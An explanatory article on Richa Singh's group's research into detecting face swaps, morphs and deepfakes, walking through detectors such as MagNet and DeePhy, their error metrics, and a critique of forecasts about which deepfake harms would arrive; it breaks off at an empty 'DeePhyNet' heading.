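# Richa Singh's research on detecting deepfakes and manipulated faces

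## What are manipulated faces, and what harm do Singh and her co-authors expect from them?

Richa Singh is a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur. She works on biometrics, the automatic recognition of people from their faces and other bodily traits, and on telling genuine pictures of faces from altered ones. Since 2017 she and her colleagues have written programs that detect face swaps, blended faces and deepfakes. They have also built large collections of fakes for other researchers to test their detectors on. One of these, ILLUSION (2025), has about 1.37 million samples.

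Singh earned her PhD at West Virginia University. Her staff profile, IIT Jodhpur's *Richa Singh*, lists more than 400 publications and her role as 2022 programme chair of CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. She was the first researcher from India to hold that post. A profile on an Indian government portal, IndiaAI's *Richa Singh*, also lists adjunct professorships at West Virginia and at IIIT-Delhi, where she has held a research fellowship too. Her most regular collaborator is Mayank Vatsa. Akshay Agarwal worked with them on the early detectors, and students such as Kartik Narayan, Kartik Thakral and Rishabh Ranjan worked with them on the later datasets. Singh seems to have said little in public about deepfakes on her own, so the views below come from joint papers and belong to all their authors.

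### Kinds of manipulated face

A face swap puts one person's face, the source, onto another person in a target image or video, keeping the target's body, background and movement. *DF-Platter*, by Narayan, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how FaceSwap, a widely used open-source program, does this with a shared encoder and two decoders. The encoder is a network that compresses a face into a short list of numbers, and each decoder is a network that learns to redraw one of the two people from those numbers. Because both people's faces pass through the same encoder, the numbers capture what their pictures have in common, such as pose and expression. To make the swap, the program encodes a frame of the first person and passes the result to the second person's decoder, which draws the second person's face in the first person's pose.

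Reenactment keeps a person's identity but transfers another person's expressions to their face. *Facing reality?*, a 2022 report on deepfakes by Europol, the European Union's police agency, cites a 2018 video in which the filmmaker Jordan Peele laid his own voice and mouth over footage of Barack Obama. Attribute editing changes a characteristic such as hair colour, apparent age or gender. A wholly synthetic face depicts no real person. Many such faces come from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which pairs two models. One makes images, and the other estimates whether an image came from the real training data. Each improves against the other until the second can no longer distinguish generated images from real ones.

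A morph blends the faces of two or more people into one image that resembles each of them. Ordinary graphics software can make one without a neural network by finding matching points on the faces (the corners of the eyes, the outline of the mouth), moving them to a position in between and mixing the pixels. A morph made this way is a manipulated face but not a deepfake, because a deepfake is an image, video or recording that a deep neural network has made or altered to show something that did not happen.

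Any of these can be used to mislead a face recognition system. Biometrics researchers call this a presentation attack, and *MagNet* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2021) divides such attacks into physical and digital ones. In a physical attack, the impostor puts something in front of the camera, such as a printed photograph, a screen replaying a video, or a mask. A digital attack alters the image itself by swapping, morphing or other editing. The attacker may want to escape recognition, pass as somebody else, or share a single identity with an accomplice. The paper treats adversarial attacks separately. These are also digital, but they use changes that people generally cannot see to fool one specific neural network.

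### Counting a detector's mistakes

A detector typically scores each image for how suspicious it is, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system rejects the image. The system can make two kinds of error, measured by APCER, the share of attacks it accepts as genuine, and BPCER, the share of genuine (bona fide) faces it flags as attacks.

Suppose a detector scores five genuine faces at 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.70, and five attacks at 0.35, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. The errors then depend on the threshold:

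| Threshold | Attacks accepted (APCER) | Genuine faces flagged (BPCER) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0.50 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.75 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

The equal error rate (EER) is the rate at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, here 20%. A lower EER is better. The area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine sample. This example has 25 possible pairs of an attack and a genuine face, and the attack scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUC is 22/25, or 0.88. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.0.

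Papers often hold one error rate fixed and report the other, because a bank or a border agency cares about a particular trade-off between the two. Agarwal and colleagues review an earlier morph detector that a border post could hardly use, because when set to let through 5% of morphs, it wrongly flagged between 14.38% and 41.78% of genuine faces, depending on the test.

### From fooling machines to fooling people

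The group's earliest paper on the subject, *SWAPPED!* (2017), treated Snapchat face swaps as a threat to face recognition, and identity fraud was still the concern in *MagNet* four years later. Agarwal and colleagues point out that people can now bank remotely using their face as the credential. An attacker who alters the image may get into somebody else's account.

Their other main example is passport fraud. Two people blend their photographs, and one submits the morph with a passport application. If the office accepts it, the picture on file resembles both people, and either can travel on the passport. Studies they review suggest that this works. In one, people comparing faces accepted half-and-half morphs in more than 68% of cases. In another, a commercial recognition program matched every digital morph to the original faces, and still matched more than 95% after the experimenters printed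 the morphs and scanned them back in. The result for printed morphs matters because many countries still accept printed photographs. These figures don't measure how often people attempt this fraud.

In the later papers, the victim is usually a person looking at a screen. *DeSI* (2022) has social media in its full title. Narayan and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that most deepfakes are entertainment, such as parody films and app filters, but they are concerned about defamation, misinformation or propaganda, and fraud. Their one worked example is a deepfake video of a popular politician, made during the 2020 Delhi state election, that by some estimates reached about 15 million people. That figure measures only the video's reach, not how many people thought it was real or whether it changed any votes.

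By 2025, misinformation had become the main justification for the research. In *ILLUSION*, Thakral, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) begin with the billions of users of Facebook, YouTube, Instagram and TikTok. They designed one of their test sets to resemble fakes "crafted for mass misinformation campaigns", and in their ethics statement they call the dataset "instrumental in the global fight against misinformation". This work grew alongside research on the older concern. Thakral, Vatsa and Singh, for example, contributed to a 2023 paper, *PhygitalNet*, on detecting physical and digital presentation attacks with one system.

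A detector faces a different task on a social network than in a passport office. A passport office controls how people take and submit photographs, and it can send a doubtful case to a clerk. A social network gets video of every quality, most of it genuine. If a detector with an equal error rate of 5% checks 1,000 videos, one of which is fake, it will probably catch the fake, but it will also flag about 50 genuine videos. A detector whose error rate looks tolerable on a balanced test set can therefore be useless on a platform where fakes are rare.

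### The forecast that 90% of content would be synthetic

How rare they are therefore matters, and the *ILLUSION* paper relies on two statistics from the web. One is a count of 95,820 deepfake videos online in 2023, up 550% from 2019. This is hard to reconcile with figures Europol cites from the detection company Sensity, which found 85,047 deepfake videos in December 2020 and reported that the number was doubling every six months. At that pace there would have been more than five million by the end of 2023. Either the doubling stopped almost immediately or the two counts covered different things, and either way the trend is much less certain than the 550% figure implies.

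The other statistic is a projection that up to 90% of online content may be synthetic by 2026. Thakral and colleagues cite a web page of AI statistics for it. Europol's 2022 report contains nearly the same sentence, but attributes the estimate to "experts" and cites one book in a footnote, Nina Schick's *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse* (2020). The business article *How ‘synthetic media’ will transform business forever* also credits Schick with the number. The figure in *ILLUSION*, a 2025 conference paper, probably comes from her book by way of Europol. If so, it is one author's estimate from 2020, made before ChatGPT or the current image generators existed, though it reads like a consensus projection in the paper.

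The year of the forecast is nearly over, and several groups have measured the share of AI-written text. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detection model over 10,000 English-language webpages from July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship in 10%. Because much of the web is old, they also looked only at pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, where the share was 35%. The second figure is less reliable. Pew Research Center explains in its account of the method that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a readable date and that those pages are not a random sample.

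Other measurements of new material range from about a third to a half. FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026) quotes a study that classified roughly 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports a higher figure from the marketing agency Graphite, which found that about half of new articles are mainly AI-generated, a share that has barely moved since early 2025. Graphite counted only articles and listicles of at least 100 words, where machine writing may well be most common.

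None of these figures reaches 90%, so the forecast has done badly where it has been checked. But the figures cover only text, while the forecast covered "content" of every kind, and there is no comparable measurement for pictures or video, the media that Singh's group studies. Pew's sample of public webpages also leaves out much of the content behind logins. Even a correct forecast would have been a poor measure of harm. A blog post polished with a chatbot doesn't deceive anyone about an event, and Europol says in the same passage as the forecast that most synthetic media is made for games, to improve services or to improve quality of life.

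### Which harms arrived

*The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, May 2026) is the most direct challenge to these papers' account of the threat. Raza argues that detection research prepared for face-swapped videos of public figures that would swing elections or destroy trust in video evidence, but that the predicted harms did not happen. The harms that grew instead were sexual images made of classmates and acquaintances without their consent, phone scams with cloned voices, and fraud through emotional manipulation.

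Raza sorted 438 detection papers from 2017 to 2025 by the threat they address. Excluding 49 surveys and other general papers left 389, of which 276 (71%) concerned face swaps or talking-head videos of public figures. Another 111 concerned audio, and nearly all of these used recorded clips, although a scam call would have to be detected within seconds. One paper dealt with sexual imagery made by peers, one with fakes spread through private messaging, and none with live streams.

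The evidence of harm looks very different from these expectations. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child sexual abuse material, assessed 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. In South Korea in 2024, sexual deepfakes circulated in more than 500 schools, and over 80% of the identified suspects were minors. Raza writes of thousands of victims, but one of the two press reports cited for this gives the education ministry's count as 799 students and 31 teachers. Also in 2024, an Arup employee transferred $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was synthetic. There is no documented case of a deepfake video deciding the result of the 2024 elections in the United States, India, Indonesia, Britain or the European Union. The nearest candidate is an audio recording released just before Slovakia's 2023 vote.

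Raza considers two objections in the paper. The first is that the political disaster may still be coming. Raza accepts this, but replies that a possible future harm cannot justify neglecting a present one to this degree. The second is that the research may have prevented the disaster. Raza replies that journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users exposed the known fakes, and that nobody has published a record of a detector stopping a dangerous video.

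The comparison has weaknesses. Keyword rules sorted the papers, with no check against hand labels, and the sample includes few papers from security conferences. The harm figures count videos, complaints and dollars, which can't be put on one scale. But the ratio is 276 papers to one, so correcting some misclassified papers would still leave a large imbalance. It is harder to tell whether the categories are the right ones. The original 2017 deepfakes were pornographic face swaps of celebrities, so a detector for swapped faces might help a schoolgirl as well as a president. Raza answers that detectors already lose much of their accuracy when moved between datasets of public figures, and that there is almost no evidence that they transfer to other people.

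This record supports some of the harms listed in the Singh group's papers better than others. Political deception by video, the example that *DF-Platter* leads with, has the least support. However, IIT Jodhpur states that Singh's detection systems were deployed to prevent the spread of misinformation in India's 2024 general elections. That would be the kind of deployment Raza could not find, but the profile does not identify who used the systems or what they detected, so it does not show whether detection made a difference.

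Singh and her co-authors were right to expect fraud. Much of it was carried out by telephone, where a face detector cannot help, but some took the form they expected. Deccan Herald's *Sudha Murty's deepfake video misused for investment scam* describes a fake video that used the face and voice of an Indian member of parliament to promote bogus investments. Under Raza's scheme, this is a public-figure deepfake, the over-studied kind, but it was still doing damage. The group has also begun to study sound, and *ILLUSION* includes cloned voices. In *Audio Spoof Detection for Indian setting*, Akanksha Singh (2025), who also co-wrote *ILLUSION*, reports that fact-checkers in India find fake audio a more urgent problem than fake video.

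The introductions to *MagNet*, *DF-Platter* and *ILLUSION* do not mention sexual imagery, though the word "defame" could cover it. The omission is conspicuous because, by Raza's count, sexual imagery has the most victims of any deepfake harm. UNRIC's *Artificial intelligence*, a United Nations information page, says that deepfake nudes made among peers disproportionately target girls.

Raza's paper barely covers identity fraud against face recognition, where the group's research began. None of its threat categories covers a morphed face in a passport file, and the terms used to select its papers include none for morphing or presentation attacks. Europol, however, lists document fraud and fooling banks' identity checks among the crimes that deepfakes can assist.

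## How did the early work detect face swaps made with phone apps?

Singh's group studied retouched portraits before face swaps. In *Detecting Facial Retouching Using Supervised Deep Learning* (2016), Bharati, Singh, Vatsa and Bowyer used a deep Boltzmann machine, a type of layered neural network, to tell retouched faces from untouched ones. Agarwal and colleagues later listed this detector's accuracy as 87.1% in a table of results on GAN-made faces. They don't explain how a 2016 detector got a score on images from StarGAN, a generator published in 2018, so the figure may come from other data.

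Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2017) next turned to fakes that anybody could make on a phone. *SWAPPED! Digital face presentation attack detection via weighted local magnitude pattern* introduced a collection of Snapchat face swaps and a method for detecting them. In 2021 the same four researchers extended the method, renamed it MagNet and added two more sets of fakes, calling the three sets together IDAgender. Both versions rely mainly on a hand-designed description of skin texture, which they feed to a simple classifier.

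### The Snapchat videos and the other two sets

For the genuine part of the Snapchat set, the researchers recorded 129 videos of 110 people over two months. Each video lasts about six seconds and was filmed with a phone's front camera outdoors, in a hallway or in an office. For the swaps, they photographed another 84 people from the front, then gave Snapchat one of these photographs and a host video. They made 612 swapped videos using 31 hosts.

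According to Agarwal and colleagues, the filter locates the eyes, mouth and outline of both faces and fits a 3D mesh that moves with the host. It then transfers the central part of the photographed face and blends the boundary, leaving the host's hair, ears and background unchanged.

The authors then tested whether a face recognition system would match the swapped faces to the people whose faces they had inserted. They took 30 random frames from each swapped video and used FaceVACS, a commercial recognition program, to compare them with a gallery of new photographs of those people. The closest match was the inserted person about 90% of the time. But being the closest match in a small gallery is easier than passing a bank's identity check, which also requires the match score to exceed a threshold. The authors don't report how many frames would have met such a threshold.

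The researchers also played a face-swapped video of a phone's owner to the phone's camera, and reported that an iPhone unlocked every time. They don't say which iPhone model they used or how many times they tried. The result is surprising if the phone used Apple's Face ID, because Face ID measures the depth of a face and a screen is flat.

The second set, IdentityMorphing, has 1,200 morphs of celebrities from the website morphthing.com. The researchers blended two faces in 500 of them, three in 450 and four in 250. In the examples they show, FaceVACS matched a morph to both of its contributors with a score of 0.999.

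The third set comes from FaceApp, a phone app that edits facial attributes. The researchers photographed 125 people in controlled lighting and used the app to change each person's apparent gender, make them older and make them younger, which gave 375 altered images. Such edits might let a person escape recognition, but the evidence is mixed. In the examples, the match score fell from 0.999 to 0.187 after an age change and to 0.397 after a gender change, which the researchers call successful evasion. Over the whole set, however, the share of faces that the program identified correctly dropped by only 2–3 percentage points from more than 99%. The altered faces could perhaps fail a check with a strict threshold, but they would rarely hide anyone from a search.

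### The Weighted Local Magnitude Pattern

The detector relies on the smoothing that software has to do to blend the join when it swaps or morphs faces. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels more alike, so a program that measures small differences between them might find edits that people can't see.

An older texture method, the local binary pattern (LBP), already compares each pixel with its eight neighbours. It records a 1 for each neighbour at least as bright as the centre and a 0 for each darker one, and reads the eight digits as a binary number between 0 and 255. This keeps the direction of each difference but discards its size. The Weighted Local Magnitude Pattern (WLMP) keeps the size:

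1. Take a 3×3 patch of pixels and find the absolute difference in brightness between the centre and each of its eight neighbours.
2. Sort the eight differences from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply them, in that order, by 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128.
4. Combine the results into one number, and replace anything above 255 with 255.
5. Do this across the face and count how often each value occurs. These counts form a histogram.

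The histogram goes to a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of examples and tries to leave the widest possible gap on each side. The classifier's output is the detector's score.

The authors' prose goes from the eight products to a "final output value" without naming the operation in between. Addition is the natural reading, since a binary number is also a sum of weighted digits. On that reading, two nearly flat patches come out like this:

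| Sorted differences | Weighted sum | Value recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 32 + 64 + 128 = 224 | 224 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 + 256 = 376 | 255 |

The second patch reaches the cap because a single neighbour differs from the centre by two brightness levels out of 256. Any patch with a difference of two or more also reaches it, since 2 × 128 is 256. If brightness comes in whole numbers, a patch can score below 255 only if its differences are all 0 or 1. Sorting puts the ones last, so these patches can have only nine scores: 0, 128, 192, 224, 240, 248, 252, 254 and 255.

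The histogram would then be little more than a count of very flat patches, grouped by how many neighbours are one level away from the centre. Such a count is reasonable when looking for smoothing, but it is much cruder than one would expect from 256 possible values. The researchers' program may scale the numbers differently before applying the cap.

Their explanation of the weights also conflicts with their formula. They write that sorting and multiplying are meant to give more weight to neighbours similar to the centre pixel. But with the differences in ascending order, the most similar neighbour gets a weight of 1 and the least similar gets 128.

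The formula is probably right, and the sentence explaining its motive, which describes the reverse, is probably a slip. Agarwal (2020), a doctoral thesis that Singh and Vatsa supervised, describes the weights as depending on the magnitude of the difference, to highlight irregularities. The 2021 paper also reports a test of the opposite order, with the largest weight on the smallest difference, and the results were clearly worse. The equal error rate rose from 18.2% to 25.5% on Snapchat videos and from 24.5% to 29.3% on single frames.

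### What MagNet added

MagNet repeats the procedure on a filtered copy of the image. Each filter is a 3×3 grid of numbers that a program slides over the picture, multiplying and adding to bring out edges or other fine details. Agarwal and colleagues took the filters from an early layer of GoogLeNet, a neural network for classifying images. This layer supplied four blocks of filters, each 64 deep, and they averaged each block into a single 3×3 grid.

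They used these filters without retraining them on fakes. The early layers of such networks tend to respond to edges, and they expected the remaining traces of a swap to be small irregularities around the eyes and mouth. Filters from VGG-Face, a network built for face recognition, did 2–3% worse. Simpler linear filters derived from 50,000 patches of natural images also did worse, by at least 2.2 points of equal error rate.

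A second support vector machine scores the filtered version, and MagNet's final score is a weighted sum of the two scores. The researchers choose the weights for each dataset by trying combinations on the training data. For a video, they average the scores of its frames.

The whole procedure took 0.2 seconds per image on an ordinary desktop processor without a graphics card, while a neural network took 3 seconds on the same machine. This speed was a good reason to use hand-designed features at the time, especially for a check that might have to run on cheap hardware.

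### Results on the phone-app fakes

On Snapchat videos, MagNet had an equal error rate of 13.2%, down from 18.2% for the 2017 method and 21.7% for LBP. The test was fairly demanding because, in each of 30 runs, the researchers trained on one group of genuine videos and about 60 swaps made with three or four hosts, then tested on the rest. The group's own 2016 detector for physical attacks had the highest error rate, 25.6%, although it had done well on physical attacks. Features that detect a physical fake in front of the camera apparently don't work well on digitally edited faces.

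The errors were less balanced when the authors set the threshold beforehand on part of the training data. MagNet then accepted 5.6% of the swapped videos and flagged 20.2% of the genuine ones, compared with 29.5% for the 2017 method. A false alarm rate of 20.2% is still too high for verifying a phone's owner.

The comparison with neural networks used single images or frames. These are the equal error rates, in percent:

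| Detector | Snapchat | IdentityMorphing | FaceApp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | 18.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| LBP | 27.1 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| VGG-16 (general image network) | 17.7 | 4.7 | 18.3 |
| XceptionNet (image network) | 19.7 | 7.9 | 10.2 |
| S-MIL (deepfake video network) | 16.9 | 9.4 | 8.6 |

On Snapchat frames, S-MIL and VGG-16 had slightly lower equal error rates than MagNet, but the differences are small enough to treat the three as equal, and the two networks' results varied more from run to run. On the other two sets, MagNet did far better than the networks, but so did LBP, a much older and simpler method that counts texture patterns. LBP's error rate was about 1%, so the fakes in those sets were probably easy to detect.

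Agarwal and colleagues suggest that morphthing.com leaves stronger traces than Snapchat because it doesn't smooth its output and often blends people of different ethnic groups. Snapchat smooths its images so that people can post them straight away. The researchers also describe FaceApp's changes to age and gender as drastic.

The detectors may also have partly learned to recognise the app. The fakes had all been through Snapchat, morphthing.com or FaceApp, each of which may resize and compress images in its own way, while the genuine videos in the Snapchat set and the genuine photographs in the FaceApp set came from a camera. The authors describe no control in which genuine pictures pass through the same app without a swap or edit, so it is hard to know how much of the score comes from detecting the manipulation.

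Testing on a different app gives some protection against this. When the authors trained the detectors on Snapchat and tested them on FaceApp, MagNet had an equal error rate of 12.0% and an AUC of 0.94. VGG-16 had an equal error rate of 46.1%, close to guessing, and an AUC of 0.56. This is probably the best result in the paper, because the test used a kind of edit that was absent from the training data.

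It needs two qualifications, though. First, MagNet had an error rate of only 0.4% on FaceApp images when it trained on them, so the change of app multiplied its error rate by 30. Second, the authors report that MagNet's AUC was at least 7% above those of the older texture methods they tried, a much smaller lead than it had over VGG-16. Much of its advantage over VGG-16 may therefore come from using texture at all, and only some of it from WLMP.

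### Claims of perfect detection

The paper's most striking claims are about fakes made by other people. For example, it reports "perfect detection performance" on a set of deepfakes by a MagNet trained only on Snapchat swaps. The set appears to come from the Swiss research institute Idiap. Researchers there picked 16 pairs of similar-looking people from an existing video collection, trained a lower-quality and a higher-quality face-swapping model for each person, and made 320 swapped videos at each quality level.

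The evidence for perfect detection is an APCER of 0.0%, meaning that MagNet accepted none of the fakes as genuine. But a program that flagged every video would also have an APCER of zero, and the authors give no BPCER, the share of genuine footage wrongly flagged, for this test. That rate may have been high, since MagNet wrongly flagged 26.5% of genuine frames even on the Snapchat set, where the training and test videos came from the same kind of source. The authors may have reported only one kind of error because Idiap's collection consists of swapped videos, but the original footage is public, and they could have measured the BPCER by running the detector on it.

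The second claim is 100% accuracy on FaceForensics, a large set of reenacted videos. The paper lists twelve other detectors with accuracies between 96.8% and 99.96%, but the comparison seems to mix accuracy per video with accuracy per frame. Agarwal and colleagues tested on genuine and altered videos of 150 people, about 300 in all. One mistake would lower accuracy by a third of a percentage point, so nobody could score 99.93% or 99.96% by counting videos. Those figures, most of which the authors took from an earlier paper, presumably count frames.

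MagNet's average error on frames was 1.00%, and nine of the twelve listed detectors did better. Averaging MagNet's scores over a whole video removed the remaining mistakes, and might well have done the same for the other detectors.

Results on FaceForensics were also a poor predictor of performance on phone-app swaps. A ResNet-18 network that Kumar, Vatsa and Singh had used to detect reenacted videos scored 99.96% on FaceForensics but had an equal error rate of 30.0% on Snapchat frames.

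The third claim is an equal error rate of 2.05% on "real world" deepfakes from YouTube, compared with 6.89% for the best neural network. Agarwal and colleagues collected more than 2,300 faces of each class (they give both 2,338 and 2,388), split them randomly into five parts, and trained on four parts at a time while testing on the fifth. They mention YouTube videos, but their footnote links to only one.

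This procedure doesn't keep frames of the same video, or pictures of the same person, on one side of the split. Consecutive frames are nearly identical. If the faces came from unbroken stretches of video, a random split into five would leave about 96% of test frames with at least one immediate neighbour in the training data. A detector could then do well by memorising the particular clip, including its lighting and compression. The error rate on single frames was almost nine times as high in the Snapchat test, which separated the attack videos by host. The YouTube result doesn't show how MagNet would have handled a new video, although the authors did learn from MagNet's mistakes, many of which involved low-quality images.

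Their experiment with two GANs is more informative because it changes the generator between training and testing. When MagNet was trained and tested on SRGAN images, it missed 0.20% of the fakes. When it was trained on StarGAN images and tested on SRGAN images, it still performed well, but it missed 6.90% of the fakes, about 35 times the earlier share, and its equal error rate rose from 0.08% to 3.52%.

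*Swapping Face Images Based on Augmented Facial Landmarks and Its Detection* also pairs WLMP with a support vector machine, this time to detect swaps made by aligning 81 points on each face. Like Snapchat's filter, that technique transfers part of one photograph onto another and has to blend the seam. A generator that creates the entire face leaves no such seam, so a detector built around blending is less likely to work on its output.

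## How did later work detect deepfake videos and trace how they were made?

To build MagNet, the researchers had to decide in advance what traces a fake would leave. The group's other video detectors are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples to tell fakes from genuine footage. The researchers still choose the network's input, and three detectors published between 2020 and 2023 differ mainly in their input. One uses separate parts of the face, another adds the image's frequencies, and the third exaggerates motion in the video.

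### Five views of one face

In *Detecting Face2Face Facial Reenactment in Videos*, Kumar, Vatsa and Singh (2020) set out to detect videos made with Face2Face, a program that transfers one person's facial expressions to another person's face in ordinary video. Face2Face fits a mathematical model to each face, with separate settings for identity and expression. It then puts the first person's expression settings into the second person's model and redraws the second person's face. In uncompressed video, this tends to leave edges near the nostrils and the corners of the chin. Platforms such as Facebook and WhatsApp compress uploaded videos, which removes many of these details.

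The detector works on one frame at a time:

1. It finds the face and crops a square around it, which removes most of the background.
2. It cuts the square into a 2×2 grid, so that each quarter holds one eye or one cheek, and resizes the whole face and the four quarters to 224×224 pixels.
3. Each of the five pictures goes to its own ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, which gives one score for "genuine" and one for "altered".
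4. A final layer weighs the ten scores and produces the decision.

The quarters are included because a network given only the whole face relies mainly on the nose and mouth, and tends to miss errors around the eyes and along the edge of the face.

Adding four more networks doesn't guarantee that they contribute anything. When Kumar and colleagues trained the system only on the error of its final answer, it came to depend on the whole-face network. They therefore minimised a sum of six errors:

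L = L(face) + L(left eye) + L(right eye) + L(left cheek) + L(right cheek) + λ × L(final answer)

Each L is a cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Suppose the whole-face network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and a cheek network gives it 0.5. Their errors are about 0.11 and 0.69, so training still strongly corrects the cheek network, even if the final answer is already right. The best value of λ was 1, which gave 91.20% accuracy on heavily compressed frames. With λ at 100, the error on the final answer dominated training, and accuracy fell to 87.50%.

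The test used ten frames from each of 150 genuine and 150 altered FaceForensics videos, or 3,000 frames. Accuracy was 99.96% without compression, 99.10% with light compression and 91.20% with heavy compression. A single ResNet-18 on the whole face scored 99.93%, 97.70% and 88.20%. On uncompressed video the difference is one wrong frame against two, so only the compressed results are much use for judging the design. The 91.20% under heavy compression looks like the best run, because Kumar and colleagues also report a mean of 90.40% with a standard deviation of 0.30%. The typical gain from the extra networks under heavy compression would then be closer to two points than three.

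A more useful result came from training at one compression level and testing at another. These are accuracies in percent, where guessing would give 50:

| Trained on | Tested on uncompressed | Tested on light compression | Tested on heavy compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 99.96 | 58.26 | 52.66 |
| Light compression | 99.56 | 99.10 | 55.43 |
| Heavy compression | 96.73 | 95.76 | 91.20 |

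A detector that is almost perfect on clean video is close to useless when the same kind of fake is heavily compressed. Training on heavily compressed frames largely fixes this, but lowers performance on clean video by about three points.

### Frequencies and motion

In *MD-CSDNetwork*, Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) gave their network a second description of each image, its discrete cosine transform. The transform treats an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes in brightness to fine detail, and calculates how strongly each pattern contributes. Many generators make the final image by enlarging a small internal one, which can leave the wrong amount of fine detail even where the face looks natural.

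One branch of the network takes the pixels and the other takes the logarithms of the wave strengths. At four points, a "cross-stitch unit" mixes the two branches' values. For example, if the pixel branch has a value of 2 at some position and the frequency branch has 5, the starting weights of 0.9 and 0.1 turn these into 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3 and 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.7. Training then adjusts the weights, and a classifier decides from the branches' joint output.

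The main test set was FaceForensics++, which has 1,000 YouTube videos and four altered versions of each. On lightly compressed videos, the network reached 97.28% accuracy and an AUC of 0.993. The AUC was 0.951 with pixels alone and 0.811 with frequencies alone. Joining the two branches only at the end gave 0.979, and the cross-stitch units added the last 0.014, so most of the gain came from using both inputs. On Celeb-DF, a collection of celebrity face swaps that was not in the training data, the AUC was only 0.688.

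Both of these detectors judge frames separately. Mehra, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Motion Magnified 3-D Residual-in-Dense Network for DeepFake Detection*, relied on changes between frames instead. Programs that alter a video often do nothing to keep consecutive frames consistent, which leaves small errors in the motion. The detector crops a short clip to the face and uses a neural network to exaggerate each pixel's changes over time. It then subtracts the original clip from the exaggerated one, and passes both the exaggerated clip and the difference to a 3-D network, whose filters span several frames as well as an area of the picture. The detector uses the scores of a video's clips to decide whether to label the video fake. The same four researchers had outlined the method in *Detection of Digital Manipulation in Facial Images (Student Abstract)* (2021).

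Average accuracy on heavily compressed FaceForensics++ was more than 93%. At that compression level, MD-CSDNetwork scored 87.57% when trained on all four manipulations together, but averaged about 92% when trained on each one separately. The size of the improvement depends on which of these is the fair comparison.

Mehra and colleagues also asked whether detectors do worse on ethnic groups that are scarce in the training data. They made 248 fake videos of Indian people and trained three detectors on different mixtures of Indian and Caucasian faces. When the training data included only one group, performance on the two groups differed by up to 19.92 points. They conclude that the effect diminishes once the smaller group exceeds 30% of the larger one. Their figures support this only weakly, because at 50%, three of the six comparisons still had gaps of 11 to 14 points, and only equal numbers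 brought every gap below five. Each group had only about 110 genuine and 110 fake videos, so a handful of videos could have changed these results considerably.

### A face swapped more than once

These detectors only classify videos as real or fake. In 2020, Jain, Majumdar, Singh and Vatsa built a network that also identified which GAN made a picture, a task called model attribution, according to *DeePhy* (Narayan, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022). Someone could take an existing deepfake and swap the face again with another program, but methods for model attribution usually assume that only one program made the fake. Narayan and colleagues call the history of these swaps deepfake phylogeny, by analogy with a family tree.

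They started from 100 YouTube videos of people of Indian origin and made 5,040 fakes with three face-swapping methods: FSGAN and FaceShifter, which use GANs, and FaceSwap, which uses the shared encoder and two decoders described earlier. The counts follow from making 280 videos for each sequence of methods:

| Swaps | Sequences | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | 3 × 280 = 840 |
| Two | 3 × 3 = 9, including the same method twice | 9 × 280 = 2,520 |
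| Three | 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, with each method once | 6 × 280 = 1,680 |

There would be 27 possible sequences of three swaps if methods could repeat, so the dataset covers only some of them. Every video with three swaps contains all three methods, so a program that always answered "all three" would get a third of the attribution answers right.

Consider a video of person A. FSGAN replaces A's face with B's, and FaceSwap then replaces B's face with C's. A viewer now sees C's face with A's body and background. There are three separate questions to ask about it:

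- **Detection:** is the video fake? The correct answer is yes.
- **Attribution:** which methods made it? The correct answer is FSGAN and FaceSwap, in either order. Narayan and colleagues give no credit for finding only one.
- **Order:** what was the sequence? The correct answer is FSGAN, then FaceSwap. "FaceSwap, then FSGAN" would pass the attribution test and fail this one.

Order is likely to be the hardest because the second program redraws much of the area where the first left its traces. The benchmark of six existing detectors bears this out. The researchers trained each one separately for each task, and for the last column they first trained it on other deepfakes made with the same three methods. The figures are accuracies in percent:

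| Detector | Detection | Attribution | Order | Order, with earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MesoNet | 84.85 | 73.18 | 45.15 | 48.96 |
| Meso-Inception | 85.76 | 75.87 | 49.86 | 48.92 |
| FWA | 82.94 | 82.78 | 54.04 | 49.16 |
| XceptionNet | 83.77 | 81.48 | 50.77 | 49.61 |
| DSP-FWA | 88.13 | 88.77 | 60.65 | 69.38 |
| CapsuleNet | 88.89 | 90.86 | 62.87 | 60.15 |

Narayan and colleagues call 62.87% the best result for order, but their table lists 69.38% for DSP-FWA, a detector of the distortions left when a face is warped into place. Both are poor for practical use but far above chance, about 5.6% with 18 possible sequences. Averaged over sequences, the better DSP-FWA result falls from about 82% for one swap to 75% for two and 55% for three.

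How often people chain face swaps is unclear. The follow-up paper, *DeePhyNet* (Thakral, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), describes the practice as popular on social media, particularly Instagram, but cites only two web pages for this, about AI and virtual influencers.

### DeePhyNet

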